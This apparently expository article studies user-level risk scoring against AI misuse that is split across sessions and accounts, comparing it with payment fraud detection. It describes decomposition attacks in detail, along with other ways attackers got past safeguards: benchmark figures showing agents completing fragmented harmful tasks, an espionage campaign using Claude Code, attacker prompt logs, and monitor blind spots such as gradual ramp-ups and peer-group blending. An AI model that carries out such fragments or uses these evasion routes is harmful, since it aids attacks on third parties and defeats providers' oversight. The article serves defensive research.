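# User-level risk scoring against AI misuse split across sessions

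## How harmful tasks are split up and why message filters miss them

People can split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary, and may send them days apart or from different accounts. Providers, the companies that run AI models, commonly screen traffic with message-level filters, which are classifiers that judge a single request or reply without the user's history, so they can miss a task split up this way. User-level risk scoring is meant to catch these users by keeping a running estimate, built from many conversations, of how likely each user is to be pursuing a harmful task. The approach borrows from payment fraud detection, where banks look at a customer's past spending, the pace of transactions and links between accounts.

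The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a group the company believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organizations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers built a program outside the model that stored the plan, gave Claude one technical job at a time, collected the results across sessions (a session is one continuous conversation or agent run, with its own context) and chose the next job. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the human operators mostly approved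 the move from one phase to the next.

The operators deceived Claude by splitting up the task and also by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic has not separated the effects of the two.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described the detection under oath in December 2025. According to his written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the attackers ran a network of many accounts and had separate instances of the model do parts of the work on different targets. The parts often seemed benign and formed a malicious pattern only when put together. An automated system flagged the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts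 as they found them.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, summarize this as stitching evidence together across separate agent sessions. That description fits the investigation well but fits the initial detection less clearly. Anthropic attributes detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack, and Graham listed cyber classifiers and pattern-matching rules among the company's systems without saying which one flagged it. The case is therefore good evidence that linked records expose a split task once somebody is looking, but weaker evidence that a score based on linked records would have started the search.

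The method has since spread. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported finding the same operating model in every class of actor it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### The decomposition attack

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into fragments, which are requests that each look harmless. The attacker, or a model the attacker controls, first works out which fragments would help. The attacker then sends them to the target model, keeps the useful parts of the replies, and combines them where the provider cannot see.

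Splitting up a task takes a lot of effort, and it only makes sense because the strongest models refuse harmful tasks they could do, while models without safeguards will attempt anything but may not be capable enough. An attacker with an unguarded model can use it for the harmful parts and send the difficult parts to a stronger model as innocuous requests.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured how well splitting a task between models works for an attacker in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They wrote 100 programming exercises with three security flaws each, giving 300 cases in which the attacker wanted working code with a particular flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a frontier model at the time, succeeded in none because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded in about 3 percent at best. When Opus did the harmless programming and Llama did the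 harmful remainder, the success rate was 43 percent.

The less quoted rows of their results are just as informative. Llama 2 13B reached only 4 percent with help from Opus, apparently because it was too weak to make use of good answers. Mistral 7B reached 24 percent with no help at all, and 50 percent with it. The attack pays best for someone whose own model is nearly useless alone and still competent enough to finish the job. (GPT-4 did the grading, and all these models are long superseded, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.)

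A month later Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave the decomposition attack its name. Glukhov had already argued in 2023, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, that refusals cannot guarantee safety when a harmful task is a combination of harmless ones. The 2024 paper turned the argument into a measurement. A small attacking model had to answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. It could put subquestions to a larger model, which sat behind a filter on both requests and replies. If p₀ is the probability that the attacking model gave to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the probability afterward, the leaked information is

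p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Multiplying by p₁ keeps trivial gains from scoring high. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and one from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

On the biology questions, decomposition leaked about twice as much as a standard automated jailbreak, which tries to trick the model into answering the forbidden question directly. Leakage was 0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. Decomposition also triggered fewer filter flags. With the first attacking model, it averaged 0.34 flags per attack, typically over six exchanges, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, decomposition had a clear advantage with only one of the two attacking models.

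A later paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found that decomposition helped the attacker modestly on cybersecurity questions and more on biology questions. In its experiments, a weak model wrote the fragments, a strong model answered them, and the weak model combined the answers.

### How far apart the fragments are

An attacker can spread fragments over three distances, and each calls for a wider view from the defender.

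When a harmful task is split across messages in one conversation, the provider can look for it without extra data about the user, because everything needed is in the transcript, which the provider must hold to run the model. A filter that reads only the latest message will miss the pattern, but one that reads the whole conversation has a fair chance of catching it.

When a user splits a task across sessions, the current transcript doesn't show the earlier requests, because each new session starts empty. The defender needs a stateful monitor, which keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. Someone has to decide what to keep and for how long, and those choices affect users' privacy.

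When a task is split across accounts, even a perfect record of each user is not enough, because the defender must first work out which accounts belong together. Attackers have good reason to split tasks this way. Brown and colleagues found that a monitor reading one context at a time caught fragments spread over accounts only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. Organized groups, at least, can also get many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

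The 2025 espionage campaign used all the room available. Its jobs ran over many sessions and several days, under many accounts.

### Why a better filter does not settle it

A classifier with a larger model and more training data would catch some fragments of a harmful task, but not all. Attackers can be careless, and a fragment may carry a trace of its purpose that a better classifier would detect.

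A fragment that carries no trace of the harmful task can be identical, word for word, to a legitimate user's request for the same help (a matched benign request). A message-level filter takes only the text as input, so it must give both the same score, however large or well trained it is. The provider can only choose whether to allow or refuse that text for everyone. Suppose 2,000 people a month ask a coding agent to check which of a list of login credentials still work, and one of them stole the list. Refusing the request stops the thief but turns away 1,999 administrators, while allowing it helps all 2,000. A better classifier can estimate the 1 in 2,000 odds more precisely, but it cannot identify which user is the thief.

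The thief and the administrators differ in what else each person asked for, in what order, how fast, and from which accounts, and none of this appears in the message itself.

Glukhov and colleagues proved a more general version of this point. They define a safety condition that limits the total harmful information an attacker can be expected to extract over a fixed number of queries. One mechanism that meets the condition withholds answers at random, more often when the worst-case leak is larger. Honest users want much of the same information, so the mechanism also makes the model less useful to them, and the paper proves that any defense meeting the condition does so to some degree.

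The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has a limited number of queries. A provider can enforce such a limit only if it knows which queries come from the same attacker, so even this message-by-message defense needs some notion of a user.

### How often current models fall for it

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav built the DecompBench benchmark to measure the effect of splitting up harmful tasks on agents that act through real software (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, ICML 2026). They began with a catalog of 335 individually neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack templates by hand in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each template is a graph of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Filling the templates with concrete actions, files and names produced 253 tasks.

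Each task had to meet four conditions: the whole task is plainly harmful, no single step completes it, every fragment is harmless alone, and a weak model without safeguards cannot do the whole task directly. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine fragments, six on average.

Seven agents then attempted every task both as one prompt and as fragments, with the conversation history wiped after each fragment. Wiping the history imitates an attacker who uses a new account for each fragment. Only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over from one fragment to the next. Six of the agents behaved much alike: GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3. The small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B refused far less from the start.

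| | Whole task | Split into fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Tasks refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks fully completed, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Tasks fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The refusal figures for split tasks, if anything, overstate how often the agents refuse, because Kothamasu and colleagues count a task as refused if the agent declines any one of its fragments. Each task has six fragments, so if refusals are independent, the six agents declined only about 1 to 3 percent of the fragments they saw.

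Three dedicated filter models did no better, labeling about 97 percent of the fragments benign. DecompBench requires fragments to look harmless, so this high figure mostly confirms that they do. Real attackers may be less careful. The benchmark also contains no honest traffic, so it can measure how much a filter misses but not how many ordinary users a stricter one would block.

Most failures on split tasks happened because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3 to 32 percent of failures, depending on the agent. Two stronger agents, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than their smaller counterparts, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking.

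As a check on the fourth condition, they also gave the undivided tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model modified not to refuse. It never refused, but it failed every task. Jones and colleagues' experiment showed the same gap between complying with a request and being able to carry it out, though an attacker in 2026 could run a more capable model than this one at home.

### What attackers' own logs contain

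Benchmarks show what is possible, but there is less evidence of what attackers actually do, and the best of it comes from their mistakes. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally left the material exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

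Talos found that attackers split risky work across sessions and files, and judged this an effective way to bypass safeguards. The clearest example was Hephaestus, a toolkit that carried out intrusions autonomously, from initial reconnaissance to persistent access. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 playbooks, and no agent held the full objective. Talos found evidence of multiple successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, but little or no sign that a model had objected. It attributes this to the safeguards evaluating each request on its own.

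Attackers also get past safety controls without splitting tasks. Mascellino (2026) emphasizes splitting in the headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but in Talos's own account, one of the most common methods was claiming to own the target, which models often accepted without proof. Another attacker met refusals and switched to an uncensored model, which was capable enough to do the work. No monitor at the first provider would have seen what happened after the switch. Talos doesn't report how often each method appeared, and its evidence comes from attackers who left their logs exposed, who are probably less careful than others.

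Two of the cases help show what looking beyond single messages can achieve. In one, an unskilled operator asked for a tool to stress-test a home network by flooding it with traffic. The purpose became obvious as the conversation went on, partly because nearly 2,000 Android televisions were involved. The model pushed back repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the basic tool, so the evidence came too late even though it was all in one conversation.

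The other case suggests that even a long history may not reveal a user's intent. Talos recovered 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking operator who was probing websites for weaknesses. A test environment, tracking spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company pointed to legitimate consulting, but other material, including a run of about 1.9 million password guesses, fit less well. Talos notes that with this type of work it is hard to tell whether an actor has a client or has invented one to persuade the model. A user-level risk score would be based on much the same records, usually without an analyst to read them.

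### Measuring a monitor

Four measures are useful for evaluating a monitor, whether it judges messages, sessions or users. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, which depends on the traffic, so improving the monitor doesn't change it.

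The following counts are illustrative. They describe a provider with 100,000 users, 100 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless users | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 percent. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent, and the false-positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1 percent. Both sound respectable. Precision is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7 percent, so more than nine flags in ten fall on innocent people. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

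precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny as well. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 1 percent to 0.08 percent, with recall unchanged, for half the flags to be correct.

Rates also mean little without their unit, such as per session or per user. Brown and colleagues report that their standard monitor caught essentially all single-session attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 percent per session. If the errors were independent, a user who opens twenty sessions a month would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false flag that month. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same security tester will look suspicious repeatedly while most users never trigger the monitor.

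## How payment fraud detection works and what it relies on

Banks and payment companies have scored customers for decades. As in the example above, they have to find a few bad cases in a huge amount of ordinary traffic. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, an early review of the field, Bolton and Hand (2002) called the result of the analysis a suspicion score. A high score means that a payment or account is unusual or resembles past fraud. It is a reason to investigate, but it can seldom settle whether fraud took place.

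### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a customer who usually spends about $40 at a time orders a $600 laptop online. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe the steps such a payment goes through, based on a system their industrial partner runs every day.

Automatic checks first confirm, within milliseconds, that the card is active, that the balance covers the purchase and that the customer is within the spending limit. The payment then goes through blocking rules, which are short if-then statements that investigators write by hand. These rules use only the information in the payment request, and they must be very precise because they stop the payment outright.

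After the laptop order passes, the system adds features from the customer's history, such as average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. A $600 laptop is an ordinary purchase, but the system needs the history to detect that this payment is fifteen times the customer's usual one.

Rules and a model turn these features into a score. A rule might assign 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. Engineers train the model on past payments labeled fraudulent or genuine, and it can weigh many more features at once than a person could write into a rule.

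*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common way for the company to act on the score, using two thresholds. The company approves payments that score at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the higher one and sends the rest to an analyst. Some companies challenge the customer instead, for example by asking for a one-time code.

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, scoring happens after authorization, so a high score can stop later payments on the same card but not the laptop order. Newer systems score the payment before authorizing it. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payment company Ant International allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process. Fetching the customer's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model takes about 47 on average.

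Investigators work through the alerts and phone the cardholders to ask whether they made the payment. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day. When they confirm a fraud, they block the card and go through its other recent payments, so they can label several transactions from one call. The answers go back into the training data, usually at the end of the day. If nobody disputes a payment for long enough, the company counts it as genuine.

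*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested language models as fraud reviewers, with and without the customer's recent transactions, on 16,140 transactions from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. Given only the current transaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall 21.6 percentage points below that of a conventional model. With the recent transactions added, its recall was 5 points above. Part of the change came from blocking more transactions, as the share it blocked rose from 2.2 to 6 percent. But its precision also rose by about 7 points, which more blocking alone would not explain.

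### Learning from late and partial answers

Fraud made up about 0.2 percent of the more than 75 million payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, so a model that approved every payment would be right 99.8 percent of the time. To keep their model from learning to do this, they trained each part of it on all the known frauds and a random sample of about as many genuine payments. Instead of overall accuracy, they measured how many of the 100 cards checked each day were fraudulent, because investigators have limited time.

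Fraud labels arrive late because cardholders have to notice a strange payment, dispute it and wait for the paperwork. Han and colleagues report that, for payments made through Ant International in April and May 2026, 65.5 percent of the fraud labels had arrived after 30 days, 85.7 percent after 60 and 93.9 percent after 90. These shares leave out any fraud still unreported in late October, so the true delays are a little longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model.

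Labels that arrive quickly come from investigators, who look only at what the system has already flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a model trained only on these labels was good at picking out the day's riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general. To address this, they trained a second model on the older, complete labels and averaged the two scores. This gave more precise alerts than a single model trained on both sets of labels.

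They also tried a standard statistical correction that gives more weight to the kinds of cases investigators rarely check, but it made the alerts worse. The payments most likely to reach an investigator are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave less weight to the examples that mattered.

Blocking a payment also prevents the company from finding out whether the customer was honest, because a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback (a refund that the bank forces after a dispute). If the company trains its next model on its own refusals, the model may learn to repeat them, a feedback loop that *ARMS* (2020) warns against.

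Ant International got around this by having three competing models score payments to small merchants for eight weeks without acting on the scores, then waiting for the fraud reports. The 0.5 percent of payments that the new model ranked riskiest contained 29.8 percent of the fraud, compared with 7.4 percent for the old model. A company can run this test if it only risks some extra chargebacks, but an AI provider would find it much harder to justify letting suspected attackers continue for eight weeks.

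Deng proposes a milder version, in which analysts check a random sample of cases whatever their score. But Deng proves that even with these checks, past labels can't guarantee anything about today's risk unless the company makes an assumption about how fast the risk changes. Random checks also take analysts' time, so too many cancel out the work that automation saves.

Missing labels can make a good monitor look bad. He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, describe a card-fraud case at the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company Grab. Their method flagged 466 accounts, of which 81 were on a police list of confirmed fraudsters, for a precision of 17 percent. About 15 months later, they reviewed 20 of the other 385 accounts at random. Grab had since shut down all 20, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud, and this raised the estimated precision to at least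 87 percent. The police had stopped updating their list partway through the case. (The review does rely on Grab's own later decisions, but an error large enough to bring the figure back near 17 percent seems unlikely.)

### When fraudsters change their behavior

Late labels matter more because fraud changes over time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a realistic model, whose training data was a week old, with an ideal one that had correct labels for every payment up to the previous day. The ideal model did better on every measure, so even a week's delay made detection worse.

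In the eighth week of a test by Tan and colleagues, a coordinated burst of 206 small frauds hit the exchange. A conventional model that was retrained periodically caught only 9 percentage points more of the burst than one that was never retrained, because there were no labeled examples of the new pattern yet. Claude, which read each customer's recent transactions, caught 38 points more than the model without retraining. It had no labeled examples either, but it could detect the sudden change in behavior from the transactions.

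On 55 high-value frauds, however, Claude's recall was 16 points below the conventional model's. Claude outperformed that model only after Tan and colleagues added rules derived from earlier confirmed frauds. Spotting unusual behavior helps with new attacks, but a monitor also needs reliable reports of past ones.

Despite these difficulties, the approach works. Between June and October 2026, Ant International randomly divided about 28 million transactions among its three models and let each intervene on the same small share of traffic. Chargebacks, measured as a share of the money successfully paid, were 37.7 percent lower under the new model than under the old one. The company was testing its own product, but the evidence is strong because the test used real payments and assigned them randomly.

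That success depends on four conditions: victims report their losses, losses can be measured in money, someone has verified the account holders' identities, and a payment has only a few fields. AI services meet these conditions poorly or not at all, although their lack of fixed fields is partly an advantage.

### Victims who report

Cardholders who find a purchase they didn't make on their bill want their money back, so they have a reason to report it. The bank therefore learns about the fraud from someone who knows whether the purchase was theirs.

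AI misuse has no equivalent of the chargeback. The harm happens outside the AI provider's service, and a company that suffers a break-in may never learn that the attacker used a model, or which one. In the cases described earlier, the evidence came from Anthropic's monitoring and from logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. A provider that counted every undisputed conversation as harmless would add the attacks it had missed to its training data as harmless examples.

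An AI provider would also have to rely mostly on analysts' labels, the kind that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found too narrow on their own. Those labels would be less reliable than a bank's, because a bank's investigator can ask the cardholder, who is usually the victim, while an AI provider that asks about suspicious requests would be asking the user it suspects.

Bolton and Hand distinguish fraud aimed at a service provider from fraud that the provider merely enables. Someone who pays for an AI service with a stolen card is defrauding the provider, and normal fraud detection applies. A decomposition attack is the second kind, and its closest financial parallel is money laundering. No customer complains about laundering, and it may take years to establish that a particular transfer was part of it.

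After the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, money launderers split larger sums into smaller deposits at different banks. Each deposit looks normal, so investigators have to find the pattern across transfers and accounts. Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that "only the incompetent money launderers are detected". It's hard to rule out the same for AI misuse, because without victims' reports nobody can count the cases that monitors miss.

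### A loss with a price

A bank can work out roughly when to stop a payment. If p is the probability of fraud, L the amount at stake and c the cost of turning away an honest customer, stopping the payment pays off when

pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (L + c).

If offending an honest customer costs the bank $10 (again an illustrative figure), the bank should stop the $600 laptop order when the probability of fraud is above 1.6 percent, but a $40 purchase only when it is above 20 percent. The bank will make some wrong decisions, but each will cost a known and limited amount.

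An AI provider doesn't know L. The same suspicious pattern might lead to a $100 scam or to $100 million in damage at a hospital network. With c still at $10, the threshold is about 9 percent for the scam and one in ten million for the hospital attack. No monitor can estimate probabilities that finely, and a provider that used the lower threshold would flag nearly everyone. It has to decide which kinds of harm justify more false alarms, which is partly a moral decision. The harm also falls mostly on outsiders, whereas a payment company that misses fraud often loses its own money or its merchants'.

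A fraudulent payment is itself the loss, so a bank can put a price on each one. In a decomposition attack, no fragment does the damage alone, so the provider has to estimate the harm of a whole task that it sees only in pieces. But it may still prevent all of the harm if it recognizes the task halfway through.

### Identities that someone has checked

Opening a bank account normally means proving who you are. This makes it hard to start over after a ban, and it lets the bank build up a record of one person over time.

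Payment platforms don't always have this protection either. According to He and Loh, fraudsters can create user accounts cheaply and in bulk. Accounts for taking the money out are harder to multiply, because each merchant account or bank card requires its own identity check. Fraud rings therefore tend to send payments from many user accounts to a few recipients. In the Grab case, the 466 flagged accounts led to seven merchants.

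An AI attacker has nothing to cash out, because the answers are text that can go straight from any account to the attacker's computer. So the provider has to rely on checks at sign-up, and these can be weak. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that passing a text-message check with a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. At the American price, checks for the roughly 20,000 accounts in the reseller network mentioned earlier would cost about $5,200. The figures come from social media and commercial platforms, so prices for AI services may differ. Purchased checks also often fail. In attempts to verify American Facebook accounts, one seller's checks worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent.

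Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, through more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy legitimate user could reach. Bans did little to stop the networks that supplied the accounts. AI News quotes the company as saying, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." A user-level score does little good if the user can switch to a new account for a few cents. Paid accounts are harder to replace because they usually need a working payment card.

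### Free text instead of fields

Each past payment in Ant International's model consists of an amount, an age in days and twelve other fields describing things like the card, the device and the network. Because every payment has the same fields, a computer can easily average the amounts, count payments per hour or notice a new card. Requests to an AI model are harder to compare because two people can ask for the same thing in completely different words. Before a provider can count similar requests, it needs another model to classify what each one is about, and that model's mistakes carry over into the score.

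A conversation with an AI model contains far more information than a payment record. A bank can see that a customer spent $80 at a hardware store, but not what the customer plans to build. An AI provider that keeps its records can read the user's question, any reason the user gave and the model's response. It may find the same target or piece of code in several sessions, or notice that a user who claims to be testing a client's website keeps asking about a different company's.

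Reading all this takes longer than checking fourteen fields. In the Coinbase test, Claude took about 1.4 seconds per transaction and the conventional model less than a tenth of a second. That makes Claude too slow for a bank that has a quarter of a second to decide. But an AI provider can send the reply first and review the user's sessions later that day, when the attacker may still need several more fragments.

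## Behavioral profiling of individual users

A behavioral profile is a summary of a user's normal activity that a provider compares with new activity. A bank, for example, can flag a $600 laptop purchase as unusual only because it has a record of what that customer usually spends. AI providers can build similar profiles, which should work well for detecting when a different person has started using an account. They are much less effective against someone who opens an account to carry out an attack, because that account has no history of legitimate use.

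### Building and updating a profile

The simplest profile follows one number, such as how many network scans a user asks a coding agent to run each day. Habits change, so recent days should count for more than old ones. A decayed average does this:

m_t = λm_(t−1) + (1−λ)x_t

Here x_t is today's count, m_(t−1) is the average up to yesterday, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past counts get. With λ = 0.9, a day's weight halves about once a week. The provider has to store only the current average.

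To judge a new day, the provider divides its distance from the average by the standard deviation s, which measures how much the user's counts normally vary:

deviation score = (x_t − m_(t−1)) / s_(t−1)

Suppose a user averages 2 scans a day with a standard deviation of 1 (all numbers here are illustrative). If the user runs 8 scans one day, the score is (8 − 2) / 1 = 6, which is very unusual, and the mean rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6.

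The standard deviation also needs updating, which can do more damage. If the provider applies the same rule to the squared deviations, the variance goes from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 36 = 4.5, and the standard deviation to about 2.1. A second day with 8 scans would then score only about 2.5, so one day of an attack makes the next look fairly normal. A sensible precaution is to leave flagged days out of the profile until someone has reviewed them.

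That precaution doesn't help with gradual change, because no day gets flagged. Suppose the same user's count rises by 0.2 a day, from 2 to 8 over a month, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The average rises closely behind the count, so the score never reaches 2. That is correct if the user is honest and getting into a new project, but it also means that an attack that builds up slowly is missed. Adding a second, slower average with λ = 0.99 would give a score of 5.2 on day 30 in both cases.

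A real profile tracks many numbers, and some, such as the time of day, need special treatment. *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a customer who makes payments at 2:00, 3:00, 22:00 and 23:00. The ordinary average is 12:30, when this customer never buys anything. Averaging the hours as points on a 24-hour clock face gives 00:30 instead.

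Tracking many measurements also produces many chance deviations. If a provider tracked ten measurements daily for each of 100,000 users, and each measurement followed a bell curve, about 1,350 measurements would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean every day even if nobody did anything wrong. A single unusual measurement is therefore rarely worth an alert, and the system has to combine several.

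### Results from phone and card fraud

In the 1990s, criminals in New York copied the identification numbers of other people's mobile phones to charge their own calls to the victims. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, could not reliably identify the fraudulent calls one at a time, because a call from Brooklyn that is normal for someone who lives there would be unusual for a customer in Boston. They therefore compared each account's activity over a whole day with that account's past activity.

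Their program first compared fraudulent and legitimate calls within each of 879 accounts and looked for patterns that recurred across accounts, such as calls from the Bronx at night. It then measured each customer's normal level of each pattern over 30 days without fraud. A customer who averages 5 minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of 2, gets a score of 5 for a night with 15 minutes. Someone who lives in the Bronx and calls home every night would get a score near zero for the same calls. The finished detector added up eleven such measurements, each with its own weight.

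Fawcett and Provost tested it on sets of 5,000 account-days, a fifth of them fraudulent. They set the cost of each false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and the cost of each minute of undetected fraud at 40 cents, then tuned each detector to keep the total low.

| Detector | Days classified correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
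| Jump in the customer's total airtime | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built checks combined | 88% | $6,557 |
| Eleven learned measurements combined | 91% | $5,403 |

Most of the savings came from the crudest profile, total airtime, which cut the cost by 62 percent. Adding the eleven learned measurements increased the reduction to 70 percent. But Fawcett and Provost warn that the airtime detector looks better than it is, because its false alarms fall on the heaviest users, who are the best customers. An AI provider that relied on usage volume would have the same problem. Fraud was also far more common in the test than attackers are likely to be among AI users, so the accuracy figures would not apply to AI misuse.

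The standard approach for payment cards comes from Christopher Whitrow and colleagues. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues describe it as grouping a customer's payments from the last 24, 60 or 168 hours by type, merchant or country, then recording the number and total value in each group. Whitrow and colleagues found that this helped in many cases but not all, and that the length of the window made a large difference.

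Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested fraud detection models on 236,735 payments from a European card processor, 1.5 percent of them fraudulent. Adding totals from each customer's past payments to the details of the current payment at least doubled the money the models saved. Adding the hours when each customer usually pays, together with more finely grouped totals, raised the savings further.

### Comparing users with their peers

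Comparing users with their own past behavior works poorly when everyone changes at once. Most people spend more in December, so a bank that compares each customer's December spending with their November spending will get many false alerts. An AI provider would see something similar after releasing a popular new coding agent. The alternative is to compare each user with a peer group of users who have behaved similarly in the past.

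Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, built peer groups from three months of card payments. They divided each account's history into eight segments and described each by the average amount, the number of payments and the variety of merchants. Accounts with similar histories became peers. At midnight each day in the fourth month, the system compared an account's last seven days with those of its 100 closest active peers. It flagged accounts that were far from the group's average, after allowing for correlations between the measurements.

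The test covered about 4,000 accounts, 6 percent of which suffered fraud in the final month. By comparing each account with similar ones, Weston and colleagues found frauds that would not have stood out among all customers. They also found that fraud on a peer's account can distort the comparison, so they kept only the 75 percent of peers that were closest to their own peer groups that day.

These tests could only include customers with a long record. Weston and colleagues required more than 80 transactions in three months, and Fawcett and Provost required 30 days without fraud. A new AI user has neither. The provider can start with a ready-made group, such as other users of the same product, and move toward the user's own record as it grows:

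expected value = (n × user's average + k × group's average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days on record and k is the number of days of evidence the group average counts for. Say the group averages 6 scans a day, the new user averages 2, and k is 10 (again illustrative). The expected value is 4.7 scans a day after five days and 2.4 after ninety. In the first week the provider is mostly judging the user as a typical newcomer, so it can catch little besides extreme behavior.

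Peer groups also have a weakness that matters more for AI services than for cards. If a reseller network used 20,000 fraudulent accounts in the same way, the accounts would become each other's peers and all look normal.

### What an AI provider can measure

An AI provider can profile more aspects of behavior than a phone company could, but each has innocent reasons to change.

| Measurement | Possible sign of a new operator | Innocent explanation |
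|---|---|---|
| Topics | A marketing account turns to network security | A new job |
| Tools called | The first use of a command line | A new project |
| Hours | Activity moves to the middle of the night | Travel |
| Language | Requests switch from English to Portuguese | A bilingual user |
| Volume | Requests rise tenfold | A deadline |
| Refusals | The model starts to decline requests | A novelist researching a crime |
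| Rhythm | Requests arrive every few seconds, day and night | The user has set up an agent |

*Living Off the LLM* (2025) similarly suggests logging prompts, responses, user IDs and times, and sending alerts for unusual hours or volumes, or for excessive requests for code. Refusals differ from the other measurements because they already contain a judgment about content, which a provider can also score directly.

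A profile can include things the user never states. *ProfiLLM* (2025) presents a method for estimating a chatbot user's skill in computer security from their prompts alone. The method is meant to let chatbots adapt their answers, but a provider could also use it to notice when prompts from a beginner's account start to read like an expert's. The provider would then have to keep a record of how competent each customer seems.

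The timing of a user's requests used to be a good way to tell people from programs. It is now weaker evidence of intent because many ordinary customers run agents, which can work all night. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved agents on company computers, argues that behavior alone is not enough to identify an agent. Its detector looks for a program that connects to a known AI service and also acts on the machine, for example by opening a command line. An AI provider could similarly compare request timing with what is normal for the product in use. For example, a request every three seconds is normal for a coding agent but odd in a chat window.

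The provider also needs to know which user sent each request. A company that builds an app on an AI model may send requests from thousands of customers through one account. According to Anthropic's help pages, such companies can attach a scrambled ID for each user, but they don't have to. Without these IDs, the profile combines all of the app's customers, and one attacker may barely change the average.

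### How well it works on people and agents

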